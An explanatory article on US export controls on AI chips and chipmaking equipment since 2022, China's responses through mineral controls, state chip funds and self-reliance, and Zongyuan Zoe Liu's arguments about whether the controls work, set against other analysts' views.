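# Zongyuan Zoe Liu on US chip export controls and China's countermeasures

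## What are the US chip controls, and where has Liu written about them?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to particular countries, companies or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the US rules. China has responded with its own controls on minerals and a drive to make its own chips. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has written about both countries' measures, mostly as part of a wider argument about trade war and sanctions.

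### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Before 2022, Washington applied its export controls mainly to individual companies. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), describes how the first Trump administration put Chinese firms such as the telecoms maker Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with listed goods without a licence. In 2020 BIS also claimed authority over any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

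The October 2022 rules applied to all of China. Their best-known part required exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips, which are processors powerful enough to train and run leading AI models. It covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. These included the A100 and H100, then the best chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Data-exchange speed mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must keep passing partial results to one another.

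The rules also covered chipmaking equipment. US, Dutch and Japanese firms supply most of these machines, so under American rules alone, China could still have bought many of them from Dutch and Japanese firms. Washington therefore negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls closer to its own.

The controls also barred "U.S. persons", including permanent residents as well as citizens, from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. Fortune (2022) reported that this was the first time export controls on China had applied to individuals, and that hundreds of Chinese-American executives might have to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

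Officials gave two reasons for the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. They wanted to keep the American lead in chips and AI, and they feared that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" would pass commercial advances to its armed forces. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that September that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should hold "as large of a lead as possible". In his contribution to Horowitz, McGuire and Liu (2025), *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire uses that phrase to sum up US policy from 2022 to 2025. He explains that Washington refused to sell even older chips because a buyer can link large numbers of them into a data centre good enough to train the most advanced models, and because if China had chips to spare,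 it could build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

A goal like that has no natural end point. Any chip that gets past the controls reduces the US lead, so officials have had reason to revise the rules each time industry found a way around them.

### How the rules have changed since

Nvidia got around the controls almost at once by making the A800 and H800 for China. These were versions of its two restricted chips with the data-exchange rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. They were otherwise close to the originals, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

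- October 2023: BIS stopped relying on the data-exchange rate. It judged chips instead by total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and by performance density, which relates that figure to the size of the chip. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia replied within weeks with the H20, a weakened H100 that kept fast memory and suited the running of models better than their training.
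- December 2024: the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and updated its list of restricted chipmaking equipment, as CSIS sets out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
- April to August 2025: the second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and then let them resume. The Atlantic Council, in *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, dates the ban to April and the reversal to July. BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
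- September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. It suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government.
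- January 2026: BIS put that decision into a rule. Officials would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
- May 2026: BIS issued guidance on Chinese firms abroad.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips and required licences for sales to five more countries.

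The Affiliates Rule would have stopped companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not named. But the truce that the two governments reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 put the rule on hold, together with a package of Chinese controls on rare earths, as ChinaFile notes in *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Chip policy has become part of a wider bargain in which each side, in effect, pauses some of its controls in exchange for the other doing the same.

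The November 2026 rule deals with a different gap. A Chinese company can rent time over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, without owning the chips or bringing them into China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes a case that drew attention to this gap, that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China itself. The case set the Treasury against the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the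 National Security Council.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule works. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI data centre. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although data centres run by American companies are exempt. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion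 Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and its successor never enforced.

### Where H200 sales stand

On paper, the United States has loosened controls on direct sales to China and tightened those on indirect sales. But few H200s have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then, however, Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Washington had approved ten Chinese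 buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, but about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong until China allowed them across the border.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive shortly before and has since returned, still wants to sell them there. He argued to Congress on 1 December that a total ban would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Congress may settle part of the question. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and two House committees want an export-control law by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*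 (2026).

Because the controls keep changing, any verdict on them needs a date. Liu's comment on the H200, for instance, appeared one day after Trump's announcement, before there was a licensing rule and before anyone knew how many chips Beijing would let in.

### Liu's work, and where chips come into it

Liu is the Maurice R. Greenberg senior fellow for China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, and still held that post in September 2026, when the Council put Liu on the panel of its *Media Briefing* (2026) on the latest Trump-Xi summit. The Council's profile, *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, lists a doctorate in international relations from Johns Hopkins University and the CFA charter, a professional qualification for investment analysts. The fields it lists include global financial markets, sovereign wealth funds, energy policy and the supply chains of critical minerals (metals and elements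 that industry or defence depends on and few countries supply), but not semiconductors. Liu's best-known book, *Sovereign Funds* (2023), is about how the Chinese Communist Party finances its ambitions abroad, and an earlier one is about whether the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, can free themselves from the dollar.

The training shows in the questions Liu asks. In Horowitz and colleagues, McGuire works from chip performance and production volumes, including how much computing power China could add with three million H200s and how little Huawei can make. Further down the same page, Liu discusses what each government learns from the other's conduct and how a reversal affects American leverage, meaning the power to change another government's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. Liu gives no figures on chips. Liu also starts earlier than most accounts,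 with the measures against Huawei and another Chinese telecoms firm, ZTE, in Trump's first term, then goes straight to December 2025 without mentioning the October 2022 rules.

Liu's views on chips have to be put together from a handful of texts:

- June 2024: testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress.
- April 2025: an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Liu (2025), in *How China Armed Itself for the Trade War*, begins with that spring's tariffs, which had reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones.
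- July 2025: a newspaper commentary for the syndicate Project Syndicate. Liu (2025), in *China Is Winning Trump's Trade War*, describes a playbook of defensive and offensive moves that Beijing has built up since 2018. One of them is a costly bet on domestic technology.
- 9 December 2025: the H200 comment, a signed piece of a few hundred words for the Council's website.
- 16 December 2025: a second *Foreign Affairs* essay. Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, uses the term "calibrated retaliation" for China's recent restrictions, many of which Beijing agreed to postpone after Trump and Xi met in late October. The term means countermeasures that hurt but leave room to negotiate and step back.
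- 2026: mostly interviews and essays on neighbouring subjects. They include a March podcast on the December essay, CSIS's *Understanding Chinese Power* (2026), and a *Foreign Affairs* piece on what the Iran war means for China.

Two more terms recur in this work. Domestic substitution is China's policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese products. Stockpiling means buying and storing goods before they are needed, here to protect against sanctions or a cut in supply.

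The earliest item on the list came twenty months after the October 2022 rules, and there is little sign that Liu wrote about chips before then. The Council on Foreign Relations lists work by Liu from November 2023 to May 2024 on financial sanctions, Korean trade and Chinese export credit insurance, with no mention of chips in the titles. The list therefore lacks Liu's first reaction to the controls and includes only a judgement formed after China had had time to respond.

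Only Liu's H200 comment is entirely about a chip decision. Elsewhere Liu discusses chips alongside tariffs and finance, and a sentence about one can easily be mistaken for a sentence about another. In October 2025, for example, Liu wrote that Chinese officials had reason to think the Trump administration had overestimated its leverage, but this referred to leverage from tariffs. A tariff reduces China's sales, and Chinese exporters can look for other customers, whereas a chip control withholds something China cannot yet make in sufficient quantity. China's success in withstanding tariffs is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand chip controls. Liu also appears in a 2026 *New York Times* article headed "China Bets on Technology to Resist U.S. Pressure", but a reporter chose the words and the setting, so Liu's signed pieces are a better guide to Liu's views.

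## Does Liu think the controls are working?

Liu thinks the US controls have not stopped China from pursuing its own chip industry and cannot. She also thinks Washington was wrong to loosen them. She makes both judgements in a short comment of 9 December 2025 on the H200 decision, and it is not obvious that they are consistent.

### Liu's argument about the H200

The decision came weeks after Trump met Xi in Busan, but Rush Doshi, another China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a press briefing on 9 December that China had given nothing in exchange. He attributed the decision largely to lobbying, according to the transcript, CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025).

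Liu's comment in Horowitz and colleagues is mostly about what China learns from American conduct. She writes that by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, Washington pushed China to speed up its plans for self-reliance, develop its own export controls and become more aware of "U.S. economic and systemic vulnerabilities". China also learned from the relaxation that Washington will back down "under pressure or for expedience". Future controls therefore give Washington less leverage, since a threat to withhold chips works only on a government that expects the threat to last.

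She also doubts that sales would make China dependent on American technology, one of the administration's stated aims. Beijing "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow", and wants to stop needing American chips as soon as it can.

Liu does not explain what the buyers would learn. Engineers could study the hardware, or developers could use it to train better models. Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS has said that Chinese companies obtained and copied leading technology, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). But China's main difficulty is manufacturing, and a company that copies a design still needs a factory that can make it.

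The comment ends with a much broader claim, that the United States cannot stop or deny China's "core interests and pursuit of self-sufficiency". Liu offers no evidence about chip production to support it. Her next sentence explains why Chinese leaders think they are winning the trade war, which is a separate issue.

### Do the two claims fit together?

If the United States cannot keep China from becoming self-sufficient, it arguably gives away little by selling H200s, and American companies would at least earn some money in the meantime. Nine days after Liu's comment, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar case for the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). ITIF wrote that the ban had achieved "exactly what China wanted" and that the H200 belongs to a generation of chips that Nvidia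 first released in 2022 and has since replaced with Blackwell.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a more hawkish think tank, thinks, like Liu, that Beijing wants self-reliance, but it opposes selling chips to China. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, FDD (2025) argued that Chinese companies stockpile chips whenever sales are briefly allowed, as they did with the A800 and H800 in 2022 and 2023, while Beijing's policy of self-reliance stays the same.

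Her point about leverage has the same problem. If denying China chips does it no lasting harm, Washington has little leverage to lose when its threats become less credible.

The best reply to Liu is that delaying China has value even when the controls fail to deny it the technology. Michael Horowitz, one of her two co-authors, made this argument at the briefing, saying that export controls "generally buy you time" but do not prevent people from doing things. The following year, Charles Wessner of CSIS came to a similar view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), which concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. On this view, the controls are working if they make China's self-sufficiency arrive later, even if China never stops pursuing it.

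Liu comes close to arguing that the controls work by delaying China. She describes their purpose as "slowing China's tech rise", calls the reopening a "respite" for China, and says that the 2018 ban on sales to ZTE effectively crippled the company, all of which implies that restrictions hurt. But she never says that the chip controls were slowing China down, by how much, or whether the time gained was worth the extra push towards self-reliance.

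Liu blames the faster drive for self-reliance on "imposing and then relaxing" restrictions, but imposing them would account for most of the acceleration. A Chinese company has a strong reason to support a domestic supplier if it cannot buy American chips, and a weaker one if it can buy them this year but may not be able to next year. This part of her argument therefore counts against controls in general at least as much as against inconsistent ones.

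Some analysts do blame the controls themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that they convinced Chinese officials and firms that they had to become self-sufficient, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* holds that cutting off supply pushes China to develop its own chips more effectively. Others think the controls made little difference to Beijing's plans. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign firms as domestic ones improved. Jessica Brandt, who also spoke at the briefing, said Beijing committed to making its own chips long ago, for strategic reasons, and that selling or renting American chips to China would not change that.

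If Brandt is right, Liu's two claims become easier to reconcile. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, the research centre that Horowitz directs, argues that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would still hold back its AI. On this view, Washington has in effect already provoked China, and selling chips would give up the benefit of the controls without undoing the provocation.

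### What McGuire and Horowitz say the sales would give away

Chris McGuire, the third author of the brief, calls controls on AI chips the only US policy capable of slowing China's AI progress. He thinks China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so chips are its only serious constraint. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. McGuire thought Nvidia could sell three million H200s there in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power China could add that year.

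He set out the underlying figures a week later in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), which compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the gap to grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Under Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips would perform worse than its best existing chip, the Ascend 910C.

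McGuire says this is because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot get the machines it needs. It is stuck with a 7-nanometre production process, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but McGuire finds that this would not be enough. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the target described by people familiar with its plans, and four million in 2027. The total computing power it produces would still fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

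These are forecasts, and they compare only one company on each side, but they draw attention to chipmaking equipment, which Liu never mentions in her comment on American components. Trump's decision reopened sales of a chip but left the controls on machines in place, and China would need those machines to "build tomorrow". McGuire told the briefing that the chip controls depend on the equipment controls, because China could otherwise make the chips itself. But Horowitz warned that the Dutch and the Japanese might become less willing to hold back their machines if they saw Washington selling advanced chips for money.

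Horowitz is more concerned with military risk and timing. He expects economic competition over AI to last a long time, but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027, although Horowitz says it is unclear whether Beijing intends to do so. He also cites research showing that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia chips. A delay of two or three years could matter a great deal if a war came within that time, even if China caught up later. He does not estimate how much H200s would add to what the Chinese military can do with the chips it has.

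At the briefing, Horowitz also offered what he considered the best defence of the sales, which is that no single chip is critical if the competition lasts a generation and neither country can lock the other out. McGuire similarly conceded that a modest quantity of H200s would matter much less than a very large one.

### What became of the H200s

China ultimately received far fewer than three million chips. The January 2026 rule limited exports to half the number sold in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips. By McGuire's arithmetic, that many would have raised the computing power China could add in a year by roughly 60 percent, still a large gain. The limit also depended on exporters certifying their own sales figures, and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing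 Policy for H200s* judged the enforcement weak.

Beijing held up H200 sales more than Washington did. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May 2026 because their government objected. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because "they want to try and develop their own".

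Several of the ten approved buyers did receive 10,000 chips each later in the year. But even if all ten had, the total would be 100,000, a thirtieth of the quantity in McGuire's scenario. The much larger stock held in Hong Kong would add to that total only if Beijing let it in.

China's refusal to buy chips it cannot make may be partly a bargaining tactic. Doshi and McGuire both saw its earlier refusal of the H20 that way. After China rejected that weak chip, Washington offered the much better H200. Doshi expected Beijing to buy many of them while making the process painful enough to win access to even better chips. But Beijing held out for most of a year even though, as AsiaOne reports, its own companies faced growing demand for computing power, so it probably means what it says about self-reliance.

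This is good evidence for Liu's view of what Beijing wants, but it gives little support to her view of how Beijing would pursue it. Her comment appears under the heading "China Is Happy to Take Advantage of Trump's Open Door", but China mostly did not take advantage. She expected it to buy US chips first and build its own later. Instead, officials restricted purchases to promote domestic production.

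The evidence on whether Washington backs down under Chinese pressure is also mixed. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, describes the 2025 reversal on the H20 as an implicit admission that China's pressure works when it uses raw-material licences and investigations of American companies. This supports Liu, but in November 2026 Washington tightened its rules on remote access days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, so China cannot count on Washington backing down.

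Beijing may have concluded instead that American supply is unreliable, which would explain why it refused chips when Washington offered them. But Liu's point about leverage holds only if China is now less afraid of the next control, and distrusting American supply would not necessarily make it less afraid.

### How far China has got with its own chips

Chinese companies are gaining share of their home market. The market research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would reach 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports a finding that Chinese companies benefited from the American restrictions.

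A larger market share does not necessarily mean China has enough chips, though. If Beijing keeps out H200s, domestic suppliers gain share even when they cannot meet demand. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI processor dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) in 2025, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. SemiAnalysis attributed the gap to Huawei's lack of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington had restricted in December 2024. This is unusually direct evidence that a control limited output.

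China's own targets also suggest that it has a long way to go. One goal of its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Duchâtel in *China Trends 24*, is full domestic capability below 22 nanometres, which includes every process used for advanced AI chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of 70 percent self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028. Rasser, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, calls that timetable "not credible" for leading-edge chips. TrendForce, according to Electronics360, expects steady improvement over five years rather than a sudden leap.

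Smuggling makes it harder to judge whether the controls are working. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips that reached China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and examined the ownership of one importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth. Some of Huawei's apparent progress also came from abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire thinks most existing Ascends may contain them.

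These leaks show that the controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but not that China can do without those chips. Much of what it has achieved under the controls may have depended on foreign hardware, so better enforcement might achieve more than the record so far suggests. Enforcement could certainly have been better. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce put the company on the Entity List only on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal.

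### The gap in AI, and what delay is worth

In December 2025 McGuire put Chinese AI models "several months" behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. To keep up, Chinese developers can rent American chips abroad and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A developer that learns from a finished model avoids some of the work of discovering the same abilities. The gap between models is therefore a poor measure of how well China could do with its own chips and research, and its small size doesn't show that chips matter less than McGuire thinks. Distillation also means that chip controls alone cannot maintain the gap.

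Rhodium Group has estimated what delay might amount to in computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it withdraws the H200 licences and effectively stops both smuggling and unauthorised remote access. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China expands its own production:

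| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through US companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both cases, which supports McGuire's argument. But if Chinese factories do well, the American advantage under strict enforcement falls from 12 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030. In that case Liu would be right that the controls could not stop China, though they would still have delayed it by several years.

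How much those years are worth depends on the effects of recursive self-improvement, in which AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Companies increasingly do this, but Liu does not discuss it. If it eventually gives whoever is ahead a decisive lead, delaying China by even a year could settle the contest. If its effects build up gradually, China can catch up later and the delay is worth much less. Rhodium Group presents this as the central disagreement between supporters and opponents of tighter controls. It thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither side's policy, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues to work towards self-reliance. Liu complained of a similar inconsistency in 2025.

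## How does Liu say China has responded?

Liu divides China's preparations into defensive and offensive measures. Defensive measures, such as stockpiling and domestic substitution, reduce what other governments can withhold from China. Offensive measures, such as export controls on critical minerals, give China something to withhold in return. Liu set out this division in her June 2024 testimony and applied it again in 2025 to the trade war as a whole.

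### Stockpiling and preparing for sanctions

In June 2024, Liu testified mainly about finance at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Stockpiling and Mobilization Measures for Competition and Conflict* (2024), while other witnesses covered food and energy. She said China was trying to protect itself from sanctions like those Western governments imposed on Russia in 2022, when they froze its foreign currency reserves. Beijing has encouraged trade in its own currency, the renminbi, built its own system for international payments and passed laws that let it punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. It also lends renminbi to other central banks, which Liu compared to store credit because the money is useful mainly for buying Chinese goods. Even so, she thought China could not fully withstand Western financial sanctions.

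In this testimony, Liu described chips as a reason for Chinese anxiety, quoting officials, academics and state media who saw American semiconductor policy as an attempt to contain China. Most of the statements she quoted date from 2021 and the first nine months of 2022, so by her account many influential Chinese had already decided before the October 2022 controls that China needed to be self-sufficient. When a commissioner asked whether China was preparing for war, she answered that it was preparing for the worst case but was mostly trying to reduce its vulnerabilities.

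Liu did not mention any stockpile of chips or chipmaking equipment when she discussed self-sufficiency and retaliation. Another witness, Gabe Collins, who testified on energy, told the commissioners to distinguish food and fuel from goods such as semiconductors, which could strengthen China as a competitor.

Chinese companies' purchases of the A800 and H800 and the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC are better evidence of stockpiling. If most Ascend chips contain those dies, as McGuire suspects, much of Huawei's output has come from a stock that it cannot easily replace. The extent of such buying is hard to measure. Companies that hold restricted chips have reasons to hide them, and Gustavo Ferreira, the agricultural economist on Liu's panel, says that even China's food reserves are a state secret.

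Stockpiling chips also protects China less than stockpiling oil or grain. AI chips lose much of their value as better ones appear, and a stockpile of one component is of little use without the others, as Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory showed.

### How state money reaches chip companies

Liu knows more about how China pays for domestic substitution than about the chips themselves. In earlier testimony drawing on her book *Sovereign Funds*, Liu (2023) explained how China creates state investment funds without the oil revenue that most such funds depend on. In 2007 the finance ministry issued bonds worth 1.55 trillion yuan, used the money to buy $200 billion of foreign currency from the central bank, and put that into a new fund, China Investment Corporation. Liu calls such funds "sovereign leveraged funds" because the state is in effect investing borrowed money.

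When a state fund buys shares in a company, the company usually has debts of its own, which add a second layer of borrowing. These debts do not appear on the government's balance sheet, but the state can lose its whole stake if the company cannot repay them. In return for this risk, the Communist Party can steer an industry as a shareholder instead of by issuing orders.

Liu's 2023 list of strategic industries included civil aviation, energy and minerals, nuclear power and shipping, but did not include chips. In *Funding Ambition* (2024), an interview with the Chinese business school CKGSB, she said she expected sovereign funds to invest more at home, particularly in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing. The Hoover Institution, which interviewed her about her book, says these funds already direct state money into chips and other industries.

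China also has a national fund specifically for chips, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"). It supplies equity capital to companies, including SMIC. Tiffert, in *Silicon Triangle*, puts the first round in 2014 at about $20 billion and the second in 2019 at about $32 billion. The third raised $47.5 billion in May 2024, according to Lim (2024) in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*. Local governments have set up funds too. The city of Beijing started one with 8.5 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), Shen reported in *Tech war*.

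Liu dates China's push for domestic technology to 2018, when Trump began his first trade war, but the policy is older. The government set up the Big Fund in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan called for China to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Liu herself told the 2024 hearing that Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, had wanted China to own more of its technology.

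American pressure may still have made the effort bigger. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) attributes changes in the fund's third round partly to US-led sanctions. However, the second round was 60 percent larger than the first, and the third was about 50 percent larger than the second, so the fund did not grow faster after the October 2022 controls. Because both increases came after 2018, they fit a claim about the chip controls less well than they fit Liu's claim that the first trade war mattered.

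### What self-reliance costs

Liu thinks this kind of industrial policy seriously harms China's economy. Her 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China's Real Economic Crisis*, argued that it has led to repeated cycles of overcapacity. Factories in favoured industries sell below cost to meet political targets, while planners have largely neglected household consumption. At the June hearing she cited electric vehicles and batteries as an example. Because Chinese households spend too little, manufacturers rely on foreign buyers, which makes China vulnerable.

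The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard Liu's testimony, later described China's economy in similar terms. Its *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a "two-speed economy", in which advanced manufacturing gets plenty of support while consumers worry about wages, jobs and debt. In *China Can Fight a Trade War*, Liu (2025) judged that Beijing was at least holding its ground against the tariffs, but that reforming its growth model would be the harder test.

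The overcapacity argument does not apply well to advanced chips, though, because China cannot make enough of them. The greater risk is that the state wastes money on companies that never produce competitive chips. The Strategist blames fraud and corruption for disappointing results in the earlier rounds. Export controls also prevent the Big Fund from buying SMIC the foreign machines it lacks, but the fund can pay Chinese companies to develop replacements. In July 2025 Liu called the bet on domestic technology "not a guaranteed win", but said few people saw an alternative.

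### The sequence of mineral controls

China's offensive measures rely on its dominance of mineral processing. In her 2024 testimony, Liu estimated that China had about four-fifths of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in products from consumer electronics to fighter jets. China cut off supplies to Japan in 2010 after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. A 2020 export control law allows Beijing to retaliate when another country "abuses" its own export controls.

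Liu expected China to use this law against the United States in a worst case, such as a financial war. She was right about which tool China would use, but Beijing used it more readily than she foresaw, restricting rare earths within ten months in a dispute over tariffs.

| Date | What China did | What the United States had just done |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium | Introduced the October 2022 chip controls |
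| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Tightened the chip controls |
| April 2025 | Restricted exports of seven rare earths | Raised tariffs |
| October 2025 | Added five more rare earths and processing technology | Issued the Affiliates Rule |
| November 2025 | Suspended the December 2024 ban for a year and put off the October 2025 controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule under the Busan truce |
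| November 2026 | Extended the suspension of the ban by two months | Extended its own suspension by two months |

The October 2025 controls went furthest. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls*, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products in which the newly listed elements made up more than 0.1 percent of the contents. China also planned to refuse most exports for foreign military use and to look closely at buyers that make advanced chips.

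The suspension of the December 2024 ban was due to end on 27 November 2026. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry announced three days earlier that it would extend the suspension until 27 January 2027. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said that the new date roughly matched the timing of the trade truce. Washington's suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January, so Beijing will have about two weeks to see what Washington does before the Chinese suspension ends.

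China has suspended only the second part of its 2024 announcement, which contains the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The first part still bars exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to the US military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### What Liu means by calibrated retaliation

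Liu calls China's retaliation "calibrated", meaning that it was bold but not reckless. The countermeasures would have hurt China as well as the United States, which showed that Beijing was willing to suffer to pressure Washington. She warns readers not to mistake Beijing's readiness to negotiate for weakness.

The design of the controls supports this description. A licence requirement lets officials speed up or slow down exports without changing the law. A suspension with an end date maintains the threat, since the ban returns automatically unless Beijing renews the suspension. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, concludes, much as Liu does, that China can adjust the flow of rare earths to manage tensions without imposing irreversible measures.

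The October 2025 controls are harder to fit into this account. Many people in Washington thought them disproportionate, but Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, has defended them as a reciprocal response to the Affiliates Rule. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* summarises his argument that each government had extended its controls to companies at least half owned by those on its list. Trump responded within hours by announcing 100 percent tariffs, according to UnHerd (2025). Both governments then backed down, but Beijing had come close to a much larger trade war.

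NKK (2025), a Swedish research centre on China, found that the new licensing procedures for rare earths also delayed deliveries to countries other than the one the restrictions targeted.

Liu also had the benefit of hindsight, because she used the term after the Busan truce, when it was clear that both governments would step back. If talks had failed, the same Chinese measures might have looked reckless. A better test is how Beijing behaves when a truce is close to expiring, and its decision in November 2026 to extend the suspension supports her term.

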